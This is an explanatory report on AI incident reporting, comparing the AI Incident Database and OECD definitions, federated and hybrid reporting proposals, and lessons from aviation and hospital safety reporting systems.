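# Federated AI Incident Reporting: Incident Databases, Reporting Duties, Usage Data and Whistleblower Protection

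## What an AI incident is and what federated reporting means

AI incident reporting is the practice of recording events in which an artificial intelligence system harms someone, or nearly does, and sharing the records with people who can learn from them or act on them. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have kept similar records for decades, but the practice is newer for AI. In 2018 the engineer Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that volunteers and editors compile mostly from news stories. The European Union and California have since required some companies to report the most serious events to the authorities, and AI companies, security agencies and non-profits run their own reporting channels. The organizations that collect these reports seldom share them with one another. Federated reporting is a proposal to connect their collections without merging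 them. Each organization would still collect its own reports, but they would all agree on the minimum information a report must contain and share reports with one another.

In an invented case, a small firm sells a health app with a chatbot. A large AI company (the developer) trained the model behind the chatbot, and a cloud provider (the host) runs the model on its servers and charges the firm for access. A man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks the chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for his back, and it answers yes. The combination raises the risk of bleeding. Four days later he is in hospital with a bleeding stomach.

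The man knows what he asked, what he swallowed and what happened to him, but he does not know which model produced the answer and may never connect the bleed with the chatbot. The firm has the conversation in its logs, along with the instructions it adds to every question, but it has no reason to look unless he complains. The host can see which version of the model handled the request and how many other apps depend on that version, but its contracts may forbid it to read the text. The developer knows that it updated the model last month and how the update scored on the developer's own medical tests. It does not know the firm's instructions, and it may never see the conversation because the model runs on another company's servers. One of the developer's engineers remembers that the update did worse on drug interactions, and that the release went ahead after she raised the problem, but she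 does not know that anyone was hurt.

The five accounts (a hospital admission, a log entry, a traffic count, a test score and a bad memory) come close to explaining what happened only when they are combined. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that signs of an incident are scattered among partner companies, cloud providers and downstream applications, and that no single actor can see them all. Automatic monitoring does not solve this problem. In an analysis they cite of generative AI cloud services, people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3% of production incidents. Those incidents were failures in running a service, which need not injure anyone. Diffuse harm to users is probably even harder to detect automatically, and some of it comes to light only if the people affected report it.

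### Incidents, near misses and flaws

Part of the problem in the chatbot case, the model's weakness on drug interactions, existed before the man opened the app. Such a weakness is usually called a flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting form, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone or something to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not harm has followed. This is the paper's broadest term. It defines both "hazard", the term safety engineers use, and "vulnerability", the security professionals' term, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. It defines an incident as a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy.

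A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, which places it between a flaw and an incident. Suppose the man goes to a pharmacy to buy the ibuprofen, but the pharmacist sees his prescriptions on screen and refuses to sell it. The flaw and the answer are the same as before, but the refusal prevents the harm.

One reason to treat flaws and incidents separately is that the people who find flaws are often not the people who suffer incidents. Outside researchers deliberately probe models for weaknesses, and Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, called on developers to give these researchers legal protection and a proper channel for reporting what they find. Wei and Heim (2025) studied reporting in nine American safety-critical industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They note that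 some hazards are visible only to experts, so a form that suits the public may be useless to a specialist. They also warn that a channel open to every kind of complaint can fill up with minor complaints about the product.

The AI Incident Database and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, disagree about whether a near miss counts as an incident. This disagreement matters most for anyone who wants to pool records.

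The database's current handbook, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), defines an AI incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. The definition includes "alleged" because the editors record public allegations and do not rule on them. A system is not implicated if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without its output, action or omission, but it need not be the only cause or even the main one. For a near harm, the system must have helped set off a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system must have broken the chain. The editors count a near harm if a robot starts to move dangerously and a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, because the safeguard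 worked. They put concerns without a qualifying event into a separate category called "issues". An AI Incident Database post that introduced the category gives the example of researchers who showed that small alterations to street signs could fool machine-learning systems. This was not an incident because nobody had yet exploited the weakness.

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. It covers four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. Health includes mental health, and a ruined reputation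 counts as a violation of rights. An event that could only "plausibly" lead to these harms is an AI hazard, a category that explicitly includes near misses.

The chatbot case comes out differently under the two schemes depending on where it stops.

| How the case ends | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| The man takes the ibuprofen and bleeds | Incident | Incident |
| A pharmacist refuses to sell it to him | Incident (near harm) | Hazard |
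| The app's own filter blocks the answer | Usually no near harm, since a safeguard worked | Hazard, if harm was plausible |
| He reads the answer and ignores it | Usually an issue or a product error | Hazard, if harm was plausible |
| A researcher finds the weakness in testing | Issue at most | Hazard, if harm was plausible |

So a near miss cannot keep its label when it moves from one collection to the other. Users of the OECD's scheme cannot easily pick it out afterwards either, because the hazard category also includes general risks that might one day lead to an incident. The pharmacist's refusal and a researcher's warning therefore get the same label. In practice, the boundary between incidents and hazards can be less clear than the definitions suggest. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how language models sort news articles into incidents,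 hazards and unrelated events, with each event taking the most common label among its articles. If two of three articles about an incident read like reports of a hazard, the incident is classified as a hazard.

The meaning of "incident" varies between fields. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* explains that in aviation, often treated as the model for incident reporting, an accident involves loss of life or substantial damage, while an incident is a case in which the risk of an accident rose substantially. An aviation incident may therefore be what the OECD would call a hazard.

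Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, and a separate estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. Nobody knows whether the proportions are similar for AI, but if they are, a register that records only injuries leaves out most of the available evidence about what is failing. The legal definitions in Europe and California are narrower than either scheme above and rest mainly on serious harm. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of governance arrangements, lists coverage of near misses and the existence of a reporting duty as separate criteria, which seems right because a jurisdiction can easily have the duty without the coverage.

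Counting incidents is also difficult, and Sidhu and colleagues list it as an unsolved problem. If the same model gives the same bad advice to 200 people through three apps, that could count as one incident, three or 200. The AI Incident Database partly addresses this by classing a distinct event as a "variant" of a known incident if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harms. But editors can do this only when they know which system was involved, and news stories about a health app will often omit which model it runs on.

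### Who makes the report

Much of the vocabulary for reporting channels comes from *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The paper distinguishes mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Under mandatory reporting, the law requires organisations to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. Under voluntary reporting, an agency or professional group invites reports from organisations and individuals, often with guidelines, and there is no penalty for not reporting. Citizen reporting is similar, but the reports come from the public, journalists and watchdog groups. In the chatbot case, a law might require the developer to notify a regulator, the app firm might choose to tell a professional body, and the man's daughter might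 send a newspaper story about him to the AI Incident Database.

Dixon and Frase count only reports to an independent outside body, so a message to an app's help desk falls outside their scheme. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product took the problem to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26% of the time and to a government agency 10% of the time. If AI users behave the same way, most will complain to the firm whose name is on the app, and the fullest collection of user reports will be in customer-service inboxes, outside the scheme. Any wider system needs a way to draw on those reports.

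### Two meanings of "federated"

Dixon and Frase use "federated" to describe a system in which a single authority prescribes a framework of minimum requirements, which government agencies and non-governmental organisations then adapt and use to collect reports. A health regulator could take the chatbot case and a transport regulator a robotaxi crash, each with questions suited to its field, but both would have to record details such as the model and its version in the same way. Someone could then notice that the same model was involved in both.

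McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, uses federation more loosely, to mean an ecosystem in which many parties, including companies and governments, collect their own incident data and share it. He built the AI Incident Database expecting this to happen, and named the organisation behind it the Responsible AI Collaborative for the same reason. Eight years later, he writes, this ecosystem "has not materialized in the way we hoped".

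McGregor's explanation starts with the law of damages. A plaintiff who sues must show harm, and a company that keeps frank written accounts of how its product hurt people is creating evidence for plaintiffs to use. So companies keep what he calls "incident analogues": complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". Governments have a different problem. They are used to sharing information about security vulnerabilities, which most parties regard as a public good, but a harm register looks like a tool for product-liability claims and predictably meets opposition. McGregor therefore advises governments to begin with security incidents and widen the scope later. That is politically sensible, but it would exclude the case of the man with the bleeding stomach, which involved no attack.

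The two ideas differ over what makes the parties cooperate. Dixon and Frase rely on an authority to impose a common minimum. McGregor has mostly relied on willingness, and his own account is the best evidence that it has been scarce. The ideas also complement each other, because common fields are of little use if nobody exchanges the records, and exchange achieves little when one body calls an event an "incident" and another calls it a "hazard". The OECD has tried to establish common fields without a world authority to impose them. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) offers criteria for both mandatory and voluntary reports that countries can adopt while keeping their own laws.

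A single central register would avoid the exchange problem. Every report about the chatbot would go to one agency, under one definition, and an analyst could compare the developer's account with the firm's. But that agency would have to understand medicine, cars, hiring and elections well enough to ask useful questions in each, and anyone who distrusted it would have nowhere else to report. A more modest arrangement is a single point of contact that forwards reports to separate agencies, so that the person reporting does not need to know which one is responsible. Wei and Heim give the example of the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of many kinds of accident and forwards those of environmental damage to the environmental regulator and those of train accidents to the railway regulator.

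Current reporting systems are closer to a set of unconnected collections. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that they were inconsistent with one another and tended not to share their data. Most have a field for the model's name and perhaps an open text box for further details, but developers told the researchers that fixing a flaw also requires the version, how the user accessed the model and the user's location. In the chatbot case, a news story might reach the AI Incident Database, a researcher might report the underlying flaw to the developer, and the firm might close a support ticket, with nothing in the three records to show that they are related.

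### The case for combining all three kinds of report

Dixon and Frase argue that mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting each fail in different ways when used alone, so a federated system should use all three. Their evidence comes from other industries and is strongest against relying on voluntary reporting. Between 1998 and 2003, New York State's mandatory hospital system recorded 11,028 adverse events. Over a similar period, the national voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, collected 176 from the same state. The US road safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021. It then ordered manufacturers and operators to report such crashes, and logged 522 in under two years.

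The two sides of each comparison don't measure quite the same thing. The Joint Commission's scheme covers events that cause death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, so a stricter definition may explain part of the hospital gap. The road figures compare crashes that officials chose to investigate with crashes that companies had to report, during years when the number of these cars on the road was growing. Still, definitions alone are unlikely to explain a sixtyfold difference, and the conclusion that organisations under-report when reporting is voluntary is unsurprising.

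The argument against a purely mandatory system rests more on reasoning than on data. Dixon and Frase point out that a duty to report covers only what its drafters foresaw, and that new kinds of harm will keep appearing because developers train AI systems under conditions that do not fully match those in which people use them. Wei and Heim give a similar example from data-breach law. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification rules, and companies then stayed silent even about breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. A company that reads its duty narrowly can comply and still leave out the important cases, which a customer or a journalist could report instead.

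Citizen reports can cover any kind of incident, but only if somebody notices it, and that person rarely knows the cause. Dixon and Frase found just two databases that tried to capture all kinds of AI harm, the AI Incident Database and a similar repository called AIAAIC. Both depended on the public to submit media stories, and their categories of harm differed enough to make comparison difficult, which is why Dixon and Frase insist on a common classification. They also want an independent board to investigate major incidents, and a rule requiring companies to design AI systems so that investigators can collect data from them. They recommend exploring automatic recording of technical details, similar to a flight recorder, and expect companies to object if it threatens proprietary data.

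### Learning and accountability

A reporting system can help people learn from failures or hold someone accountable for them. Most proposals for AI are meant to do both. Wei and Heim found that systems that do both are rare in practice, because the two purposes work better with opposite designs.

The aims of learning and accountability conflict. If the aim is learning, the most valuable thing the developer's engineer can say is that a test showed the problem and the release went ahead anyway. She is more likely to say this to a body that cannot fine her employer, will not publish her name and wants to know how the decision was made. In aviation's best-known confidential reporting scheme, which works this way, NASA receives the reports because it does not regulate airlines. If the aim is accountability, the man in hospital has good reason to want a named company, a regulator with powers and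 a record he can use in court. Anonymity protects the engineer but makes her account harder to check. Fear of penalties may make developers more careful, but also less willing to report what went wrong.

Reporting for accountability has produced results. Wei and Heim cite a finding that mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by about 10%, possibly because firms became more careful. They suggest building separate systems, each with a single purpose. A hybrid like CSET's could do this by using mandatory reporting for accountability and voluntary reporting for learning.

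Federation makes the separation harder to maintain, however. Bodies exchange records so that each can learn from the others, but a confidential account that passes from a no-fault body to a regulator becomes evidence. Removing names before sharing would help, as Wei and Heim propose for companies that fear legal or competitive consequences. It would help less in AI than in an industry with hundreds of operators, because only a few companies train the most capable models and a detailed description of the failure may be enough to identify the company. A federated system therefore needs rules that prohibit sharing some information as much as it needs rules that require sharing.

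### Usage data and insiders

Even a complete set of incident reports would not show how often incidents occur relative to use. Forty reports of dangerous advice about blood thinners suggest a much higher rate if 10,000 people asked such questions in a month than if ten million did. Calculating the rate requires usage data, which covers how much people use a system, who they are, where they are and what they use it for. In the chatbot case, the host and the app firm hold most of this data, and neither would normally attach it to an incident report. Without it, nobody can tell whether reports rose because the model got worse or because more people used it.

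The engineer's knowledge is harder to obtain. A regulator can demand an incident form from her employer, but it will not know to ask for a test result it has never heard of. She can volunteer the result, at some risk to her job. According to research reviewed by Wei and Heim, fear of identification and reprisal is a primary reason individuals do not report, and it persists even in anonymous systems. Legal protection against retaliation therefore partly determines what gets reported, and it matters most for facts that a company would rather not disclose.

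## Incident reporting in aviation, medicine and other industries

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has given American aviation a confidential way to report dangers since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, and NASA runs it. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington. The aircraft hit a mountaintop, and everyone on board died. Investigators learned that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the ASRS to this gap.

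### How a report moves through NASA's system

Anyone can report an incident or a hazard that has not yet caused one, but most reports come from people who work in aviation. Of the 8,846 reports NASA received in February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695, flight attendants 1,302 and mechanics 260. The form has space for a narrative and, at the top, a strip for the reporter's name and contact details.

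According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, drawn from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, read each report within five working days. If a report describes an urgent hazard, they can send an alert, without identifying details, to whoever can fix it. They merge reports about the same event into one record and choose some for fuller analysis. They code these under a standard taxonomy and sometimes phone the reporter with questions. NASA then sends the identification strip back to the reporter and keeps no copy. It removes other details that could identify anyone, puts the coded record in a public database and destroys the original.

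After that, NASA has no name to disclose, but nobody can go back to the reporter if a later report raises a new question. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that the agency does not check whether the accounts are true.

The protection from punishment has two parts, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. The FAA promises not to ask NASA for reports, and a regulation bars it from using them in enforcement. The second part covers a pilot whose mistake the FAA discovers some other way, for example from radar. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

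- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip serves as the proof, which gives pilots a selfish reason to report promptly.

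The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the accident investigators, with the names still attached. Under equivalent rules for AI, the engineer who knew about the chatbot's weakness on drug interactions could have reported it in confidence after the release, but a report about the man's bleeding stomach would have gone to the authorities with her name on it.

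The FAA gave NASA the job of receiving incident reports because it expected people to report more to a body with no power over them. A pilot who reports flying at the wrong altitude is admitting to a breach of the FAA's rules. A second reason to keep the regulator out, raised by Wei and Heim, is that it may not want reports that make it look bad. The FAA also runs air traffic control, and in January 2026 the Washington Examiner reported testimony that managers there "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad".

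NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts from over 2.3 million reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). ASRS cannot order anyone to make changes, but its work has led to fixes, many of them small. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that marked a closed area of pavement; after another, an FAA office agreed to correct a chart. Some fixes are much larger. NASA says ASRS contributed heavily to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit at critical stages of flight.

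### What an accident investigation adds

Congress requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, to investigate every civil aviation accident, whether or not a witness comes forward. The NTSB is not a regulator either, and its recommendations do not bind the FAA. But unlike NASA, it establishes what happened from wreckage, recordings and interviews, and publicly determines the probable cause.

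On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. A year later the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations at a public meeting, according to its *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). Anonymous narratives could not have produced such a detailed account. But such investigations normally begin only after something has gone badly wrong, and even a legal mandate does not guarantee cooperation. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy 2026), the board's chairwoman told Congress that the FAA had repeatedly failed to hand over information, and that one air traffic safety specialist would not speak to investigators until after retiring.

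The same investigation is the best recent evidence of what reporting systems can miss despite many warnings. Between February 2020 and October 2024, pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport through one airline programme, and ASRS and several other systems held more. Radar data showed that, on average 5.6 times a month, helicopters on two nearby routes came within 500 feet of aeroplanes using the airport, but the FAA had not been using the data to track this. FAA software flagged 874 potentially risky events in the area over three years. The FAA's reviewers, who mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, classed none of them as a near midair collision.

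Nobody combined these records. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that they were setting off collision alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures once it found out. After a near collision in 2013, local controllers asked the FAA to move or close the helicopter route, but it did neither. A federated system for AI could easily fail in the same way if each body holds some of the reports and none is responsible for analyzing them together. The board's remedies include an objective definition of a close encounter, a public database of such encounters and prompt notice to everyone involved.

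The Army's case suggests that fear of punishment, the usual explanation, is not the only reason people don't report hazards. Homendy describes the Army's pilots as comfortable raising safety concerns with their superiors, yet the brigade's pilots had filed no operational hazard reports of any kind in the year before the crash. Investigators could not establish why. They cite research in which pilots also attribute not reporting to the effort of filing a report and doubt that it will change anything, neither of which a promise of immunity would address.

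### What nine industries do

Wei and Heim looked beyond aviation to nuclear power, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare, all in the United States. They reviewed the literature on these industries and on AI governance, derived seven dimensions on which a reporting system can vary, and then classified selected systems from each industry. Because they chose industries with well-established reporting, the study is more useful for comparing working systems than for estimating how often new ones fail.

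The table applies their dimensions to ASRS and to the reports of serious harm that hospitals must make to state agencies. They use "situation" to mean a hazard in outside conditions where it could cause an incident.

| Dimension | Options | ASRS | Hospital reports to states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Mostly aviation workers, to NASA | Hospitals, to state agencies |
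| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety | Safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly hazards and near misses | Serious harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, with names later removed | Usually open or confidential |
| What follows a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing and public disclosure | Possible regulatory action |

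The two columns differ on almost every row, and most of the systems in the study lean towards one of them. Near-miss reporting is usually voluntary, and researchers agree that people who report their own near misses should not be punished, since nobody was hurt. Legal duties to report usually apply to severe harm such as death or serious injury. Individuals often need anonymity or confidentiality to come forward, but companies reporting under a legal duty rarely get anonymity.

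Reporting thresholds cause the most trouble. If the threshold is too low, the agency receives too many reports of little use, and if it is vague, companies exploit it. When the US road safety regulator left it unclear which documents about defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they concerned safety. One later issued a voluntary recall for the problems the regulator had identified. An agency can invite reports of any possible problem, list the types of incident that must be reported, or define reportable incidents by their outcome, the system's behaviour or a breach of procedure. Wei and Heim do not know which of these would suit AI.

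They are more definite about other choices. They suggest that governments separate learning from accountability, in which case a body without regulatory powers is usually better placed to run the system for learning. For severe AI incidents, they favour a quick first report that the company can amend as it investigates. They also want legislators to decide in advance what liability attaches to a report and whether a court can demand it.

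Several overlapping channels can work well if someone combines what they collect. The longer version of Wei and Heim's study gives the example of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, of which the FAA's systems capture an estimated 91%. One central system supplies most of the reports, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff file 7% of the reports and add detail to another 7% that someone else already filed. In American cybersecurity, by contrast, 22 federal agencies impose at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, and the results are hard to combine.

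The study's most useful case for AI may be the railways, where regulators copied ASRS closely with little success. NASA also runs the confidential system for reporting close calls on the railways, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies had joined by 2022, and some left because they thought it ineffective. Having a neutral body receive the reports was evidently not enough on its own. Wei and Heim attribute the success of ASRS partly to the FAA involving the industry in its design from the start.

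### Legal privilege in American hospitals

ASRS protects individuals from a regulator. Hospitals worry more about lawsuits, which McGregor also gives as the reason AI companies avoid keeping written accounts of harm. Congress tried to remove that worry in 2005 with a law that created patient safety organisations, outside bodies that collect and analyse hospitals' reports. Material that a hospital prepares for and sends to one of these organisations is privileged, which means that, with limited exceptions, nobody suing the hospital can obtain it. The patient's medical record is not privileged, so an injured patient can still use it in court. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected their reports from discovery, the process by which parties to a lawsuit demand each other's documents.

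After twenty years, the results are poor. *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), a review by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), found that some hospitals still do not trust the privilege. State courts interpret it in different ways, and state inspectors have sometimes asked to see protected material. Some patient advocates, however, told the reviewers that hospitals may be reporting events to these organisations simply to keep the information from patients and their families. The reviewers did not establish whether this happens.

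The law also provided for a national database to combine the organisations' data. In 2022 only three of the 44 organisations that said they worked with hospitals contributed to it. The database received 200,110 reports that year, while one organisation told the reviewers it collects 500,000. A common format exists, but only about half of the 44 use it. Of five organisations the reviewers interviewed, four had modified the format and the fifth did not use it.

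To address the problem, HHS OIG suggests what it calls a federated data model, in which each organisation would run the same query on its own records and share only the result, not individual reports. AI companies might accept this more readily than handing over their users' conversations. But the results would not be comparable if each organisation defined harm differently, and the reviewers separately recommend common definitions.

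Hospitals also fail to record much of the harm that occurs. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* checked hospitals' own systems for harm events that reviewers had already identified among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. About half were missing. In many cases staff had not considered the event to be harm, or said that recording it was not standard practice. A companion memorandum, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, examined the 94 events that hospitals did capture. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these, and they reported five. They voluntarily reported seven of the other 79. The numbers are small, but they show that a legal duty to report does little when nobody checks whether organisations comply.

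### Does reporting reduce harm?

The clearest measured effects come from cybersecurity, where a single study that Wei and Heim cite linked stricter state reporting rules to fewer consumer complaints of identity theft and data breaches. Complaints are only a proxy for harm, and because the suggested mechanism is deterrence, the result does not show that anyone learned from the reports.

Evidence that incident reporting leads to learning consists mostly of individual fixes, like the repainted taxiway. Fifty years of these fixes are real improvements and should count, but NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". Flying has also become much safer since the 1970s for many other reasons, including better aircraft and training. In medicine, studies have found that particular patient safety organisations improved care at their member hospitals, but HHS OIG found little research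 on whether the programme as a whole has made patients safer.

Hospital figures give some reason to doubt that recording more harm events reduces harm. TechTarget notes that hospitals missed 86% of harm events in the HHS inspector general's 2012 report and 49% in the one published in 2025. Yet the share of hospitalised Medicare patients who suffered harm barely moved, from 27% in 2008 to 25% in 2018. This does not prove that reporting is useless, because harm might have risen without it. It is more likely that hospitals did little with what they recorded. The inspector general found that they investigated few of the events they captured, and that fewer still led to improvements.

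Counts of reports are no substitute for such measurements, because they depend on how much people fly and how willing they are to report, as well as on how much goes wrong. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000, but flying has not become 25 times as dangerous. NASA recorded 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic reduced air travel.

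### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

ASRS is the usual model for AI proposals, and the company-run exchange SAFE cites it. But much of ASRS's appeal to reporters depends on the FAA being the single regulator of American aviation. The FAA can suspend a pilot's certificate, so its promise not to do so is valuable to pilots. No agency has that position in AI. A health regulator could offer leniency over the chatbot, but its promise would not bind a consumer protection agency or the injured man's lawyer. The developer's engineer has no licence for a regulator to suspend. Her main risk is losing her job, and a waiver of government penalties would not protect her from that.

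The AI industry also differs from aviation. Wei and Heim point out that competition may discourage AI companies from volunteering information, and that some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes rely on labour unions, which hardly exist in AI. They add that the FAA's close relationship with the airlines helped those programmes succeed, but a similar relationship between an AI agency and AI companies might look like regulatory capture.

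Open-ended use makes incidents harder to recognise. A pilot who knows the assigned altitude can see that the aircraft is 500 feet below it, but the man who asked about ibuprofen had no such standard for checking the answer. People use the same model for legal advice, software and homework, and what counts as a failure varies with the task. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026), presented at a US government workshop in May 2026, adds that AI failures depend heavily on a system's setting and data, and that their causes are hard to work out from behaviour alone. An AI version of ASRS would need analysts from far more fields than the aviation system does, and many of its reports would come from members of the public with no training in what to look for.

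Finally, one model may run in thousands of products. Aircraft share designs too, but an airline knows which type it is flying and can look up that type's record. The firm behind a health app may know which model it rents but not that the developer changed it last month, and its customers usually know neither. If the developer learns of the fault, it can correct the model for every product that uses it, but if only the app firm learns of it, the firm can add a warning to its own chatbot while the same advice continues to appear elsewhere. Turri suggests linking incident reports to public registries of AI systems, so that an investigator can follow a system through its updates. For the health app, this would help only if the registry recorded which version of the model the app was using on the day the man asked his question.

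## The AI Incident Database

Sean McGregor began the AI Incident Database in late 2018 without a regulator's backing or any power to require reports. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) describes the first version as "a humble spreadsheet". He found it difficult to name its contents. "Accidents" and "failures" left out deliberate harm, "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" did not sound like events, and "crashes" was too specific, so he settled on "incidents".

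Other people were already keeping similar lists in shared documents, and several gave theirs to the project. The Partnership on AI thanked them by name in *When AI Systems Fail*, its November 2020 announcement of the public launch. One was Charlie Pownall, whose list grew into AIAAIC, the similar repository that Dixon and Frase found. Technology companies fund the Partnership, and companies and non-profits govern it together. It sponsored the database at first, and McGregor and his colleagues later founded the Responsible AI Collaborative to run it.

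*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) credits aviation with the idea of a searchable archive of past failures and computer security with the idea of numbering them. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list gives each publicly known software weakness an identifier, so that researchers, software companies and government agencies can be sure they are discussing the same one. AI previously had no equivalent. The database's incident numbers may be its most useful feature for federated reporting, because two organisations can combine what they know about an event only if they realise it is the same event.

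By May 2026 the AI Incident Database held 6,173 reports, and in mid-November its home page showed incident numbers as high as 1828. The count of incidents is probably a little lower, because editors retire an incident number when they find that two entries describe the same event. In 2024 there were just over 750 incidents.

### How a news story becomes an incident

On 2 September 2026, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam. The news site Focus Taiwan reported that the group had allegedly used voice-cloning technology to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least NT$900 million, about US$28 million. By mid-November, the database listed the case as Incident 1824.

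Anyone can submit such a story. The form asks for the article's address, title, author, publication date and full text, and for the number of an existing incident if the article concerns one. An editor then applies five tests, which Atherton and McGregor set out in their guide:

- Is there a specific event?
- Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
- Did the system help cause what happened?
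- Was there harm or a credible near harm?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The scam easily passes most of these tests. The third takes some judgement, because romance scams are much older than voice cloning and some victims might have lost their money anyway. The editors evidently thought the software had made a difference.

Before creating a new entry, the editor searches for an existing one under likely names, places and phrases. If there is none, the story gets a new number and the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters. The title of Incident 1824 includes the word "allegedly" because the story reports an indictment, not a conviction. Other fields name the system, its developer, its deployer (here the scammers) and the people harmed.

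The editor also has to choose a date. Under the guide, the preferred date is that of the harmful event or, for a series, of the earliest event the editor can identify. The date of a lawsuit or investigation is a fallback. Focus Taiwan reported that the scam began in 2022, so under these rules an entry the editors created in late 2026 counts toward the 2022 total. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which republishes the database's yearly counts, warns that the figures for past years keep changing.

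### Reports, incidents and taxonomies

The Focus Taiwan article is a report, and Incident 1824 is the editors' account of the event it describes. If a Taipei newspaper covers the trial next year, its article will become a second report on the same incident. Later lawsuits, recalls and apologies usually go under the original number too. AI Incident Database's *Enterprise AI systems* lists 34 reports for Incident 37, which involved an experimental Amazon hiring tool that allegedly favoured men.

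The number of reports on an incident turned out to be a poor measure of how much interest it had attracted, although McGregor originally expected it to be a good one. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that a single prolific submitter had often supplied many of the reports on an incident, so it left report counts out of its main analysis.

Classification comes after the basic entry. McGregor treated dates and sources as facts that belong in every record, but he did not expect people to agree on how to classify the harms. The Partnership on AI's members often held opposite views. He therefore let outside organisations add their own taxonomies to the database, and users can choose which to search by.

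CSET's taxonomy sorts incidents by harm. It separates tangible harm, such as an observable injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, which often depends on social norms. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy covers causes by recording what a system was for, what technique it used and what went wrong technically, with each answer marked as known or potential. A third taxonomy, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), includes seven broad domains of risk, such as discrimination and malicious use.

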